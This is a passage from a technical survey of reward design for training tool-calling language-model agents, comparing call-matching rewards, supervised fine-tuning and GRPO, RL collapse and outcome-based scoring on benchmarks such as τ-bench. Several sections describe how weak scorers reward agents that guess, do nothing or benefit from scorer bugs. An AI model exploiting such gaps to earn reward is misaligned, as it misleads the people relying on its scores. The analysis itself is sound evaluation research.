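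The gated reward also has a flaw, because it ignores surplus calls. A model that makes the correct search and books a flight in the same turn still scores 1. Under ToolRL's formula, the extra tool name halves $r_{\text{name}}$, which reduces the reward from 4.00 to 3.50. Only the all-or-nothing reward treats the unrequested booking as a failure.

### Combining format and correctness

GRPO normalizes rewards within each group, so adding a constant to every reward, or multiplying them all by the same positive number, does not change the advantages. The −3 in ToolRL's formula therefore has no effect, and the factor of 6 matters only in groups where some attempts have the right format and others do not. In those groups, it determines how much correctness counts relative to format.

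Qian and colleagues varied this balance too. Shrinking the correctness score to a range of −1 to 1 lowered the BFCL score from 46.20% to 39.47% for the 1.5B model, but by less than two points for the other two. Increasing the weight of correctness gradually during training brought the 1.5B model back to 45.71% and raised the other two slightly above their original scores. Increasing it abruptly after 30 steps gave all three models lower scores than the original range did.

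Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, argue that the trouble lies in adding the scores before normalizing them. With two attempts and two yes-or-no rewards, one attempt might earn nothing while the other earns one reward or both. GRPO gives the same pair of advantages in either case, although the second attempt did better when it earned both. Their method, GDPO, normalizes each reward separately within the group and then adds the results:

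$$A_i = \frac{r_i^{\text{correct}} - \mathrm{mean}(r^{\text{correct}})}{\mathrm{std}(r^{\text{correct}})} + \frac{r_i^{\text{format}} - \mathrm{mean}(r^{\text{format}})}{\mathrm{std}(r^{\text{format}})}$$

A second normalization, over the whole batch of tasks, keeps the advantages from growing as trainers add more rewards.

Suppose one of four attempts at the flight search is perfect, two have the wrong date, and one matches the reference call exactly but lacks the required reasoning section. The last column gives the advantages before the second normalization.

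| Attempt | Correctness | Format | GRPO on the sum | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact call, right format | 3 | 1 | +1.73 | +1.58 |
| Wrong date, right format (two attempts) | 2 | 1 | −0.58 | −0.42 |
| Exact call, no reasoning section | 3 | 0 | −0.58 | −0.73 |

GRPO treats the two faults equally because the scores add up to 3 in both cases. GDPO distinguishes them, but it penalizes the missing section more than the wrong date only because fewer attempts in this group were missing the section. Dividing each score by its own spread also cancels the greater weight that ToolRL gives to correctness, unless the trainer restores it with explicit weights.

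GDPO still did better than GRPO in the experiments, which used ToolRL's data and settings and averaged five training runs for each method. The average BFCL score rose from 30.18% to 32.81% for the 1.5B model and from 39.20% to 40.87% for the 3B model. The share of outputs in the right format rose from 76.33% to 80.66% for the 1.5B model and from 81.64% to 82.23% for the 3B model. When trained with GRPO without the division by the standard deviation, the 1.5B model scored 29.26% on BFCL and never produced the right format. Liang and colleagues also compared GDPO with GRPO on a 3B model and found that GDPO raised the BFCL score by less than one point, from 51.27% to 52.13%, but improved format much more, from 64.43% to 93.81%. Separate normalization seems to help mostly with format.

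These experiments also cast doubt on the size of the effects in this section. The GRPO baseline in the GDPO study is meant to reproduce ToolRL, and the untrained models score about the same in both studies. After training, however, the 1.5B model reached 30.18% in the GDPO study and 46.20% in ToolRL, and the 3B model reached 39.20% and 52.98%. The cause is unclear. The reproduction in the *MATCH* study, which used a 7B model, came within a point of the original. Until someone explains the gap, differences of two or three points between reward designs deserve little weight unless they come from repeated runs in the same setup, as GDPO's do.

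### What a match leaves open

None of these rewards requires running the tool, so a trainer can score a million `book_flight` calls cheaply and safely, without buying a ticket. But a perfect score is no evidence that the call would work. If the airline has renamed a parameter since the reference was recorded, a call that uses the old name still gets a perfect score. And if the reference contains a mistake, like the hyphenated employee range in the people-search example, training teaches the model to make that mistake.

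The model also never has to deal with the consequences of its own calls, because each training example starts from a recorded history in which the earlier steps are already done. This may be one reason why the gains are small on BFCL's multi-turn tasks, where ToolRL's 1.5B and 3B Qwen models solved 2.25% and 3.75%, and the 7B model 18.12%. There is some evidence that training models to match reference calls improves their answers. On Bamboogle, a set of questions that each require several facts, Qian and colleagues gave the models a web search tool and scored only the final answer. The 1.5B model improved from 20.8% to 44.0% and the 3B model from 52.0% to 60.0%, but the 7B model only from 69.6% to 72.0%. Rewards that check the answer or the final state measure success directly, but they require running the tools or a simulation of them.

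A second weakness is that a call can differ from the reference and be just as good. Two search queries with the same words in a different order may return the same pages, but they are different strings. In an example from Liang and colleagues, a user wants two cinema tickets for a particular showing, and the reference call buys them. One version of the model looked up the show times first, which Liang and colleagues mark as the wrong tool. Checking the time before paying is reasonable, but a reward with a single reference call cannot allow for it.

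The same study allows an estimate of how often this happens. Liang and colleagues scored each model twice, once with a strict test of whether the call would earn the maximum correctness reward and once with BFCL's own checker. The model trained with GDPO passed the strict test on 55.30% of the non-live questions and the BFCL checker on 76.09%. On the live questions, it passed them on 33.16% and 62.37%. Format errors explain little of the gap, because about 99% of the outputs had the right format. So on at least a fifth of the single-turn questions, the benchmark accepted a call that the strict test rejected. In training, an all-or-nothing reward would treat all of those calls as failures, while ToolRL's reward would give them less than full marks. This is a reason to give partial credit, separate from the one about empty groups.

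These rewards also require reference calls, and language models wrote much of the existing data, with some errors. When Zhang and colleagues removed ToolACE examples that did not parse or that called tools missing from the provided list, only 8,183 of the 10,500 single-turn examples remained. Those checks do not catch references that are well formed but wrong.

*Tool-R0* (Acikgoz, Qian and colleagues, 2026) uses no existing data. It trains two copies of the same model: a generator, which writes a request, a list of tools and the reference call, and a solver, which tries to reproduce that call. The solver gets partial credit much as in ToolRL, but the comparison ignores spaces and treats a number and its text form as equal. The generator's reward is highest when the solver succeeds about half the time. The generator gets no credit for difficulty when the solver never matches the reference,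 since such a task is probably faulty. Before training the solver, the system discards tasks on which the solver's answers don't consistently agree with the reference. The method improved on the untrained model by 92.5% in relative terms, and did better than models trained on existing datasets in the same setup.

Agreement between two copies of one model is weak evidence that a reference is right, because both may misread a request in the same way. The generator therefore also earns points if the tool in its reference call is on the list, if the call includes all the required parameters, and if the values, other than true-or-false ones, appear word for word in the request. The flight example would lose points on the last check, because the user asks for Boston, Denver and Friday 11 December 2026, while the correct call contains `BOS`, `DEN` and `2026-12-11`. The check favours tasks in which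 the solver can copy the values, so the solver gets little practice in translating a user's words into the terms a tool accepts.

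## Copying demonstrations compared with reinforcement learning

A trainer can also use a reference call as an example to copy, through supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, give the general objective, which with the usual loss is to minimize

$$L(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(s,a) \in D_T}\big[\log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\big]$$

Here $s$ is the context so far, $a$ is what the teacher wrote next, and $D_T$ is the collection of such pairs from the teacher's own runs. The teacher is usually a stronger model. Copying gives the student a correction at every token, whereas GRPO gives one number for a whole attempt. Copying also works when the student would never find the right tool call on its own.

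Copying is weak because $D_T$ covers only the situations the teacher reaches. If the teacher never swaps Boston and Denver, no recording shows what to do when a list of flights from Denver comes back, so a student that makes the swap is more likely to go wrong again. In the worst case, the total error grows with the square of the number of turns. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of making its first error on each turn and gets every turn wrong after that. It would average about 2 wrong turns in a run of 20 and about 7 in a run of 40. If it recovered immediately each time, the figures would be 0.2 and 0.4.

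Li and colleagues looked for this effect in a coding agent with 4 billion parameters. They measured how much its output probabilities differed from the teacher's in contexts the agent itself had reached. The difference fell from about 0.27 to 0.10 early in supervised fine-tuning, then rose to about 0.126 as training continued.

RL on complete runs shows the model the consequences of its mistakes, because each step follows from the model's own earlier actions. RL on single reference calls, as in ToolRL, does not, because every example starts from a recorded history. Neither method in the two main comparisons below shows the model these consequences. The methods differ in whether the model copies one answer or tries several and gets a score for each.

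### What the demonstrations contain

*SFT or RL for Tool-Calling Agents?* (Laskar, Fu and Bhushan TN, 2026) compares three public datasets after removing near-duplicates. The xLAM dataset, produced by the APIGen pipeline, has verified requests for 4,211 APIs. Several cooperating models wrote the ToolACE conversations, which cover about 26,500 APIs. Glaive mixes tool calls with ordinary dialogue.

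| Dataset | Training examples | No call is right | Several calls at once | More than one turn | Average calls per example | Near-duplicates removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| xLAM | 56,443 | 0.0% | 54.2% | 0.0% | 1.69 | 3.5% |
| ToolACE | 9,715 | 56.1% | 17.2% | 4.5% | 0.79 | 0.9% |
| Glaive | 46,204 | 73.3% | 0.0% | 92.6% | 0.34 | 58.5% |

xLAM contains no requests that a model should answer without a tool. Glaive consists mostly of such requests and has no examples of two calls at once. Copying only one of these datasets can therefore make a model worse. SFT on Glaive lowered the xLAM scores of the two smallest models from 66.0% and 68.1% to 45.5% and 43.5%. Averaged over six model sizes, SFT on Glaive gave 64.8% on xLAM, compared with 73.7% for the untrained models and 82.5% for SFT on a mixture of all three datasets.

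### Two studies with different winners

Qian and colleagues trained models on the same 4,000 examples by SFT, by GRPO, and by SFT followed by GRPO. These are the overall scores on BFCL:

| Model | Untrained | SFT | GRPO | SFT, then GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 19.41% | 40.67% | 46.20% | 42.63% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 33.04% | 41.97% | 52.98% | 47.82% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 41.97% | 36.53% | 58.38% | 35.18% |
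| Llama 3.2 3B | 22.09% | 44.16% | 44.10% | 45.50% |

The 7B model shows the largest gap, 58.38% with GRPO against 36.53% with SFT. About 16 of those 22 points come from GRPO raising the score, and about 5 come from SFT lowering it. SFT did more damage on Bamboogle, the set of multi-fact questions with a search tool, where it cut the 7B model's accuracy from 69.6% to 30.4%. Running GRPO afterwards recovered almost none of the lost accuracy. For the Llama model, however, the two methods tied on BFCL.

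Laskar and colleagues got a different result with six Qwen3 models, from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. They trained each model on every dataset separately and on the mixture, then tested it on 1,000 held-out examples from every dataset. When the training and test examples came from the same dataset, SFT was best in 15 of 18 settings. GRPO was best in two, and SFT followed by GRPO was best in one. All three exceptions were on Glaive, and none beat SFT by more than 1.2 points. The combined method was at a disadvantage because it used half the examples for each stage.

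When the training and test sets differed, GRPO scored highest in 29 of 54 settings, SFT in 19 and the combination in 6. GRPO's average lead over SFT was less than one point. However, 18 of the 54 settings trained on the mixture, which includes examples from the test set's own source. In the other 36, GRPO scored highest in 25 and led SFT by an average of 1.4 points.

The individual results behind that average range from 34.1 points behind SFT to 29.3 ahead. GRPO's three worst results all came from training on ToolACE and testing on xLAM. Without the six settings of that kind, its average lead is 4.3 points. These failures remain unexplained. ToolACE has many requests that need no tool and xLAM has none, but learning to refuse too often doesn't easily explain the failures, because GRPO on Glaive, which has even more such requests, raised the xLAM score at every model size.

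### What could explain the gap

The test sets explain part of the disagreement. ToolRL's training data does not come from BFCL, so its comparison resembles the settings where the training and test datasets differ. GRPO usually wins under those conditions in both studies, so the results differ mostly in the size of its lead.

The method of fine-tuning matters too. Laskar and colleagues used LoRA for SFT, which freezes the original weights $W$ and trains only a small correction to them:

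$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r} BA$$

$B$ and $A$ are thin matrices, $r$ is their shared inner dimension, and $\alpha$ sets the size of the correction. With $r = 32$, as in this study, adapting a 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix means training only about 1.6% as many weights as the matrix contains. At the 4-billion-parameter model size, Laskar and colleagues also tried SFT on all the weights.

| Training of the 4B model | xLAM | ToolACE | Glaive |
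|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.6% | 28.1% | 45.3% |
| SFT with LoRA | 88.0% | 30.4% | 47.6% |
| SFT on all weights | 80.4% | 22.8% | 44.1% |
| GRPO | 83.3% | 25.5% | 46.1% |

If SFT had used full fine-tuning instead of LoRA, GRPO would have outperformed it on all three datasets at this model size. Full SFT left the model worse than untrained on two of them, much as SFT did to ToolRL's 7B model. Qian and colleagues do not say whether they used LoRA, so full fine-tuning may or may not explain their result.

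Another possible explanation is the text that the models copied. In ToolRL, the SFT examples included reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1, a larger model, whereas GRPO scored only the format and the calls and left the reasoning to the model. Qian and colleagues give an example in which an SFT model imitates phrases such as "but wait" but then fails to reject an unsuitable tool. In the 2026 study's examples, the model writes its calls directly.

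The amount of data looks less important. The other study's larger datasets, with 9,715 to 56,443 examples compared with ToolRL's 4,000, might have favored SFT. But SFT's average lead over GRPO was 3.5 points on ToolACE, the smallest of those datasets, and only 0.4 on Glaive, which is almost five times as large.

Laskar and colleagues did not equalize compute, and GRPO uses far more per example because the model generates eight attempts at each one. SFT did better on familiar data despite using less compute. GRPO's small lead on unfamiliar data might partly reflect its additional compute.

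The ToolACE and Glaive scores from Laskar and colleagues also need some caution. Their reward gives full marks for correctly making no call, and they say they used the same scoring function for evaluation. If the test sets have the same share of such examples as the training sets, a model that never called a tool would score about 56% on ToolACE and 73% on Glaive, whereas the best trained models reached 33.1% and 48.3%. The accuracy figure may leave those examples out, in which case it does not measure how often models correctly avoid calling a tool. The xLAM test avoids this problem because every request in it needs a call. SFT beat GRPO on that test at all six model sizes, by 2.9 to 6.4 points.

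A third group, Gao, Luo and colleagues (2026), has since rerun the comparison on ToolRL's data in *Teacher-Guided Tool Learning for Small Language Models via Bidirectional KL Constraints*. On version 4 of BFCL, GRPO scored higher than SFT at 3B (24.81% against 14.26%) and 1.5B (19.43% against 17.51%), but lower at 0.5B (10.67% against 14.68%). On API-Bank, GRPO scored 13 points higher than SFT at 0.5B, 4 points lower at 1.5B and 2 points higher at 3B. With one training run per setting, the smaller differences could be due to chance. SFT again left one model, the 3B, with a lower BFCL score than it had before training.

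Studies disagree on whether to run SFT before RL. Starting with SFT lowered the BFCL scores of ToolRL's Qwen models compared with GRPO alone, but in Gao and colleagues' experiments, a short round of SFT on 400 examples raised BFCL scores at all three model sizes. *One Policy Is Enough* (2026) reports that, for chemistry tools, a short round of SFT helped at least as much as RL alone.

### When reinforcement learning collapses

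RL on complete runs can make a model worse. Hao, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Why Multi-Step Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Collapses and How Supervisory Signals Fix It*, trained small models on 300 of BFCL's multi-turn tasks. The RL reward was 1 only if the whole run was correct. Qwen2.5-1.5B solved 3.50% of the test tasks before training, 16.75% after SFT and none after RL with GRPO.

The failure started in the control tokens, which mark the structure of the model's output, such as the start of a tool call or the end of the model's turn. Early in training, the model kept calls and ordinary replies apart. Later, stray call markers appeared inside ordinary replies. In the end, the model opened a call and immediately ended its turn. RL had raised the probability of these tokens until the model produced them in place of content. A plausible reason is that GRPO gives every token of a successful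 run the same advantage, and control tokens occur in all successful runs, whereas city names and dates vary.

Hao and colleagues also tested the GRPO model on ACEBench, a benchmark with other tools, using both the call format from training and an unfamiliar one. The model scored zero in the training format but almost matched the untrained model in the unfamiliar one, so it could still use tools.

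| Training of Qwen2.5-1.5B | BFCL multi-turn | ACEBench, familiar format | ACEBench, unfamiliar format |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.50% | 31.6% | 26.00% |
| GRPO | 0.0% | 0.0% | 24.75% |
| SFT | 16.75% | 24.1% | 0.00% |
| SFT, then GRPO | 17.25% | 6.5% | 0.00% |
| GRPO interleaved with SFT | 20.0% | 21.6% | 8.75% |
| The same, with written critiques | 25.75% | 25.8% | 12.00% |

In the interleaved version, the trainer runs GRPO for a while and collects the tasks on which every attempt failed, since these give GRPO no signal. It then applies SFT to correct solutions for those tasks and returns to GRPO for a longer stretch. Each correct solution also has the control tokens in their proper places, which presumably counteracts the drift. In the last version, GPT-5 mini writes critiques of the runs, and the agent learns to reproduce these as well.

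Adding correct runs directly to GRPO's groups did not help. With one correct run in every eight, the model scored 1.50%. Giving it hints during some attempts left its score at zero. Hao and colleagues suspect that training becomes unstable when the runs do not come from the model's own distribution.

SFT alone left the model unable to make any correct calls in the unfamiliar format (last column). Interleaving preserved between a third and a half of the untrained model's score. No trained model beat the untrained one on ACEBench in either format, so the gains on BFCL did not carry over to new tools.

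Running SFT first also doesn't reliably prevent collapse. Qwen3-1.7B's score still fell to zero when GRPO followed SFT, although it reached 23.25% when the two were interleaved, compared with 20% for SFT alone. Hao and colleagues attribute the collapse to a formatting mismatch, since the RL prompts contained an empty reasoning section that the SFT examples lacked.

### Correcting the model on its own runs

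A teacher can also give feedback on runs in which the student chose some of the actions. In DAgger, which Li and colleagues adapt from robotics-style imitation learning, either the student or the teacher is picked at random to act at each turn. Whichever one acts, the teacher gives the action it would take next, and the student learns to copy it. If the student swaps the cities, the teacher receives the flights from Denver and supplies the call that corrects the mistake. The teacher acts less often as training proceeds.

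On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software faults, this raised the 4B agent's score to 27.3%, compared with 22.9% for SFT, 11.6% for GRPO and 11.2% without training. The order was the same for an 8B agent. The comparison is unfair to GRPO, which had only 293 training tasks, while the other methods had 2,338. Part of what SFT taught the 4B agent was to submit a patch at all, which it did on 52.1% of the tasks before SFT and 97.6% afterwards.

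*A Comprehensive Survey of Agent Distillation across Models, Artifacts, and Harnesses* (2026) warns that a teacher's feedback on individual tokens can become less reliable as tool errors accumulate during a run. *Teacher-Student Gaps Are Not Enough* (2026) argues that a large difference between teacher and student does not show that the teacher's feedback will help, and weights that feedback by whether the student went on to succeed.

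Gao and colleagues combine a teacher with GRPO in a method called SeTPO. The student makes its own attempts, and any attempt with less than a nearly perfect reward gets a separate advantage for each token:

$$A'_{t} = A - \beta\,\big(\log p_{\text{student}}(y_t) - \log p_{\text{teacher}}(y_t)\big)$$

The flight search with the wrong date had an advantage of −0.39 under ToolRL's formula. With $\beta$ set to 1, as in the experiments, the wrong date token's advantage falls to −2.69 if the student gave it a probability of 0.5 and the teacher gives it 0.05. The advantage of the correct city, `BOS`, rises to about +0.02 if the student gave it 0.6 and the teacher gives it 0.9. Training then penalizes the wrong date more heavily and no longer penalizes the correct city. Throughout training, SeTPO also applies a small amount of SFT on complete runs by the teacher.

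SeTPO had the best overall score at all three model sizes on both benchmarks. On BFCL, its lead over SFT followed by GRPO was 7.7 points at 0.5B but only 0.02 at 3B. For the 0.5B model, removing the SFT part lowered the BFCL score from 18.99% to 16.05%. Without it, the calls kept improving, but the share of well-formed outputs dropped sharply. This fits Hao and colleagues' finding that RL needs examples to keep the structure of a call intact.

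### Which demonstrations survive reinforcement learning

The choice of demonstrations also affects how much a model still uses tools after RL. Hu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *PRIOR*, trained a 7B vision model to zoom into images and run code. They fine-tuned separate copies on three SFT datasets of 2,000 runs each, which differed in the number of calls per tool-using run, then gave each copy the same GRPO training on final answers.

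| Calls per run | Reasoning tokens before each call | Runs using tools after SFT | Runs using tools after RL | Accuracy after RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 623 | 67.7% | 75.0% | 67.7% |
| 2 or 3 | 302 | 58.5% | 20.8% | 67.7% |
| 4 or more | 161 | 50.6% | 5.4% | 66.2% |

The model that had copied the most calls almost stopped using tools. A simple model of RL shows why this can happen. Let $I$ be the share of runs that use a tool, $C$ the success rate of those runs, and $D$ the success rate of runs without one. Suppose each run's probability grows at a rate equal to its reward minus the average reward, $IC + (1-I)D$. Adding this up over the runs that use tools gives

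$$\frac{dI}{dt} = I(1-I)(C-D)$$

RL increases tool use only if the model succeeds more often with tools than without them. After SFT on the runs with many tool calls, the model scored 43.45% with tools available and 63.52% without them, so RL could be expected to discourage the calls.

Hu and colleagues suspected that these demonstrations gave too little reasoning before each call. From the call-heavy dataset they kept the 120 zooming runs and 120 coding runs with the most reasoning per call, along with 80 direct answers, and repeated these examples to keep the total amount of SFT about the same. Accuracy after RL rose from 66.24% to 69.75%. Training on a random selection with a similar mix of sources, tools, call counts and lengths gave 68.39%, so more than half of the gain came from the mix. Still, access to tools after RL raised the accuracy of the model trained on the selected runs by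 1.18 points, whereas it had lowered the original model's by 2.66.

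## Rewards for the right final state or answer

A trainer can run the agent's tool calls and score the result rather than the request. A program compares the final database with the state a correct solution would leave, or the agent's answer with a known correct one. The agent can use any method that produces the right state or answer. This approach requires tools that respond to calls, data that can be reset before every run, and a scorer that judges the outcome correctly.

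### Comparing two databases

τ-bench, a benchmark that the company Sierra released in 2024, shows how this works. An agent serves the customers of an airline or a shop. A second language model plays the customer, and the agent's tools read and change a database of reservations or orders. Each task comes with a reference solution, a list of calls that completes it correctly. Chen (2026), in *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable*, describes the scoring, which works roughly as follows:

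1. When the conversation ends, the scorer computes a hash of the database, a short code that changes if any record changes.
2. It resets the database and makes the calls in the reference solution.
3. It computes a second hash and compares it with the first.
4. It checks that the agent's messages contain certain strings, such as a price the customer asked for.

With $D_{\text{agent}}$ and $D_{\text{ref}}$ for the two databases and $h$ for the hash, the reward is

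$$R = \mathbb{1}\big[h(D_{\text{agent}}) = h(D_{\text{ref}})\big] \cdot \mathbb{1}\big[\text{every required string appears}\big]$$

Suppose the traveller wants a refundable flight from Boston to Denver, and the reference solution is one `book_flight` call. An agent that runs three searches first ends with the same reservation and earns a reward of 1. An agent that swaps the cities earns 0. An agent that makes the right booking and then an unrequested one also earns 0, although some call-matching rewards don't penalize the extra booking. In the earlier cinema example, looking up the show times before buying the tickets would not reduce the agent's reward.

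However, strict equality allows only one correct database. If two refundable flights would suit the user equally well, an agent that books the one missing from the reference solution receives a reward of 0. In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) therefore recommend that the reference include every state a successful run could produce. In their checklist, they also recommend comparing records unrelated to the task and choosing target states that an agent cannot reach by a trivial change.

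### What the outcome leaves out

The final database may not show which steps the agent took. An agent that books the first flight listed without reading the fare conditions earns a reward of 1 if that flight happens to be refundable. If the airline requires agents to read the price back to the customer before charging a card, an agent that skips this step also earns 1, unless the tools record whether the price was read back.

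An agent can also get the right answer by luck. If it is asked whether any refundable seats are left and ignores the search results, it will be right about half the time. If two of four such guesses are right, GRPO gives each right guess an advantage of +1, the same as it would give a correct reading of the list. Zhu and colleagues list other ways that searching an answer for a required string can go wrong. "The fare is not $214" would pass a search for "$214", and so would a message that lists every fare on sale.

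An agent is less likely to answer a harder question correctly by luck. To create search tasks for DeepSeek-V3.2, DeepSeek (2025) had one agent research obscure subjects and write questions with answers. Several other agents then tried to answer the questions, and a checking agent with access to search kept a question only if the first agent's answer was right and every other agent's answer was wrong.

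Tasks that the agent should refuse are a particular problem for final-state checks. Some of τ-bench's airline customers ask for something the rules forbid, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket, so the correct final database is unchanged. Zhu and colleagues found that an agent that returned only empty responses passed 38% of the airline tasks, while an agent built on GPT-4o passed 35%. If this check were used as a training reward, an agent that did nothing would get the same reward on these tasks as one that looked up the ticket and explained the rule to the customer.

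Checking whether the outcome is correct is far better than checking its form. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (Zhang, Motaali and colleagues, 2026) examines a benchmark in which an agent collects trade records page by page, removes duplicates and submits the rest. The original scorer checked the format and whether the agent's own report was consistent. It gave 0.987 to both the correct records and a set of invented ones, and 0.648 to an empty file with a tidy report.

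A second fault in the same benchmark was that its harness handled retries, pagination and deduplication. A script without any language model scored 96.8, close to the 97.5 that Kimi and Claude each scored. When Zhang and colleagues left these decisions to the models and compared the submitted records with the true ones, scores ranged from 0 to 0.974. Neither change alone revealed these differences. In training, the final reward cannot teach a model to retry failed calls if the harness already does it. τ-bench does score outcomes, but Zhang and colleagues found that switching between its four built-in harnesses changed one model's reward by up to 0.267.

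### When the scorer misreads the state

In the second step of τ-bench's scoring, the scorer loads the reference solution into the database and never restores the agent's version. This doesn't affect τ-bench's own score, because the scorer hashes the agent's version first. But Chen used separate software that scored each run after the session had ended, so it compared the reference solution with itself. This gave a success rate of 94.3% over 4,320 runs, while replaying the recorded calls on a clean database gave 65.5%. The correction lowered agents' scores by 24 to 34 points and changed which agent came first. Using the faulty scores as training rewards would mistakenly reward nearly three in ten runs.

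*Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (Liu, 2026) found related problems in the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), a public ranking that includes τ-bench's airline tasks. Scoring starts only when the agent calls a tool that ends the conversation, such as a transfer to a human, or when the simulated customer ends it. Runs with HAL's general-purpose harness often ended in another way, so only 51% of them received a score. HAL stored the rest as failures.

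Scoring the missing runs raised that harness's accuracy from 30% to 43% on the 41 tasks Liu examined, closing its 13-point gap with a harness written for the benchmark. Most of the added passes came from tasks that only required leaving the database unchanged, so they are weak evidence of skill. In 23 cases, though, the agent had made the required change but HAL had recorded a failure.

Another fault is that many of the published runs contain tool calls the agent never made. When the scorer makes the reference calls, the environment adds them to the same list as the agent's own calls. Liu found the scorer's calls in 68% of 2,334 airline records. In 58 of these, the agent called no tools, yet the record shows the complete reference solution. A model fine-tuned on these records would learn from the scorer's calls too. These calls are usually at the end of a record but sometimes in the middle,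 so cutting off the end does not remove them all.

τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, avoids the mixing by replaying the agent's calls and the reference calls in separate, newly built environments. Replaying has its own difficulties. Chen notes that a tool whose result depends on the time of day may respond differently the second time. In some telecom tasks the simulated customer has tools as well, and when Liu rescored four saved files of telecom runs, the program mistook their type and rebuilt the environment without those tools. The scores fell by 59 to 82 points. The program printed warnings about individual calls but no error, and it still produced a score. An update to the criteria for 14 of the 50 airline tasks also changed the verdict on 77 of 800 saved runs, some from fail to pass and others from pass to fail.

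By 3 November 2026, the repairs were incomplete. HAL's maintainers had reproduced the faults in their own archive within five weeks of Liu's report and posted warnings, but had not changed the archived scores or records. The maintainers of τ-bench and τ²-bench had not replied to Liu's reports, and a volunteer's fix for the telecom problem was still waiting for approval. Chen describes a proposed patch for τ-bench that restores the database after scoring, but the patch is off by default and does not restore the list of calls.

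### Real, programmed and simulated tools

Training with outcome rewards requires tools that can respond to many thousands of attempts. *EnvFactory* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three sources of tool results. Real services give authentic results, but they are expensive to use at scale, and network delays can destabilize training. Programmed environments imitate a service with code and a database. Simulated tools use a language model to read each call and write a plausible result.

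Real tools are most practical when calling them has no lasting effects. DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-V3.2 with real search services on 50,275 tasks and with real coding tools on about 30,000 more. It built the environments for the remaining 4,417 tasks, such as planning a trip.

Programmed environments are consistent, so after one call books a seat, later calls no longer show it as available. Language models can now write these environments in bulk. In *Infinity Synthetic Environments for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) generated 1,000 of them, a collection they call Agent World Model. For each one, GPT-5 wrote ten tasks, a database with sample records, a set of tools, and code that compares the database before and after a run. If any code crashed, GPT-5 received the error message and could try again, up to five times. The average environment has 35 tools and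 almost 2,000 lines of code.

Code that runs can still be wrong. Two language models reviewed 100 of these environments and found bugs in 74% and 83% of them. They judged that bugs made 14.0% and 11.5% of the tasks impossible. An impossible task gives GRPO no signal. A bug that affects only some attempts does more harm, because Wang and colleagues' reward gives 0 to a failed run whether the environment or the agent caused the failure. Environment faults affected about 4% of runs in training.

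Simulated tools are the easiest to produce in large numbers because they don't each need their own code. In *SynthTools*, Castellani, Ye and colleagues (2025) released 73,883 of them, in fields from finance to logistics. A program first checks each call against the tool's schema. A language model then looks for subtler errors, such as an end date before the start date, and writes a result that fits a description of the current state.

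### How accurate simulated tools are

Castellani and colleagues checked 200 of their simulator's replies by hand and found 94% correct. They also gave the simulator descriptions of 20 tools from ACEBench, whose real behaviour is fixed by code, and its replies matched the code on 151 of 161 calls (94%). In a larger test with deliberately difficult calls, a language model judged 86% of the replies correct. Even at 94% accuracy, a task with eight calls would have only about a 61% chance of containing no simulator errors, if errors were independent.

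*EnvSimBench* (Liu, Hui and colleagues, 2026) got much worse results by checking the state as well as the reply. It gave seven leading models the complete state before a call, the call and the tool's code, and asked them to predict the reply and every change to the state. Running the code supplied the correct answers. The models got the new state exactly right in only 32.5% to 42.3% of 400 cases, and more than half of each model's successes came from calls that change nothing. The table shows the range for all seven models and the results for one of them, GLM-5.

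| Changes the call makes | State correct, all models | Reply correct, GLM-5 | State correct, GLM-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99–100% | 77% | 100% |
| 1 or 2 | 22–50% | 94% | 44% |
| 3 to 6 | 8.5–17.5% | 81.5% | 14% |
| 7 to 12 | 4–28% | 70% | 28% |

A simulated booking could go wrong in the same way. The tool might correctly reply that the flight is booked while the simulator fails to reduce the number of free seats, so the agent could not detect the error from the reply. For four of the models, when a call made at least three changes and the simulated state was wrong, the reply was still exactly right in 50% to 64% of cases. In such cases, an outcome reward based on the simulated database would score the agent on a state that its calls should not have produced.

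The two studies contradict each other less than they seem to. Castellani and colleagues counted a reply as correct if it was appropriate, and many of their test calls required only an error message or a fact already in the description. Liu and colleagues required an exact match of the whole state, so one wrong timestamp failed a case, even though a model cannot know when the code ran. They also tested the models without extended reasoning. Their models could, however, see the full state and the code, which a simulator working from a conversation cannot. Fine-tuning a 4-billion-parameter model for the task raised the overall figure to 45.3%, but that model was also almost always wrong when a call made five or more changes.

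### Simulated and programmed tools in training

Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3 models with GRPO on the same tasks, once with GPT-5 simulating the tools and once with 526 of the programmed environments. In the programmed environments, they also compared three reward sources: a language model judging the run, code inspecting the database and the answer, and the language model judging the run given the code's findings.

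| Model and benchmark | Untrained | Simulated tools | Programmed, judge only | Programmed, code only | Programmed, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, BFCL | 54.92% | 55.52% | 51.92% | 55.66% | 64.50% |
| 8B, BFCL | 53.83% | 52.53% | 55.46% | 60.00% | 65.94% |
| 14B, BFCL | 61.25% | 67.68% | 65.44% | 65.04% | 70.18% |
| 4B, τ²-bench | 15.83% | 13.67% | 15.65% | 14.93% | 22.57% |
| 8B, τ²-bench | 26.44% | 31.30% | 26.44% | 29.59% | 33.45% |
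| 14B, τ²-bench | 36.69% | 31.39% | 31.03% | 29.50% | 39.03% |

The programmed environments with the combined reward did best in every row. With a judge alone, they did no better overall than the simulated tools. This suggests that they helped mainly because the scorer could inspect their database, and less because the agent saw accurate results along the way. Scoring with code alone was also unreliable, which Wang and colleagues attribute to faults in the environments that made the code reject successful runs.

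These gains did not carry over well to a different setup. When Xu and colleagues tested the published Agent World Model agents on four benchmarks, the 4B model averaged 25.47%, compared with 24.09% before training, and the 8B model averaged 28.65%, compared with 29.23%. On τ²-bench, both models did worse than before training.

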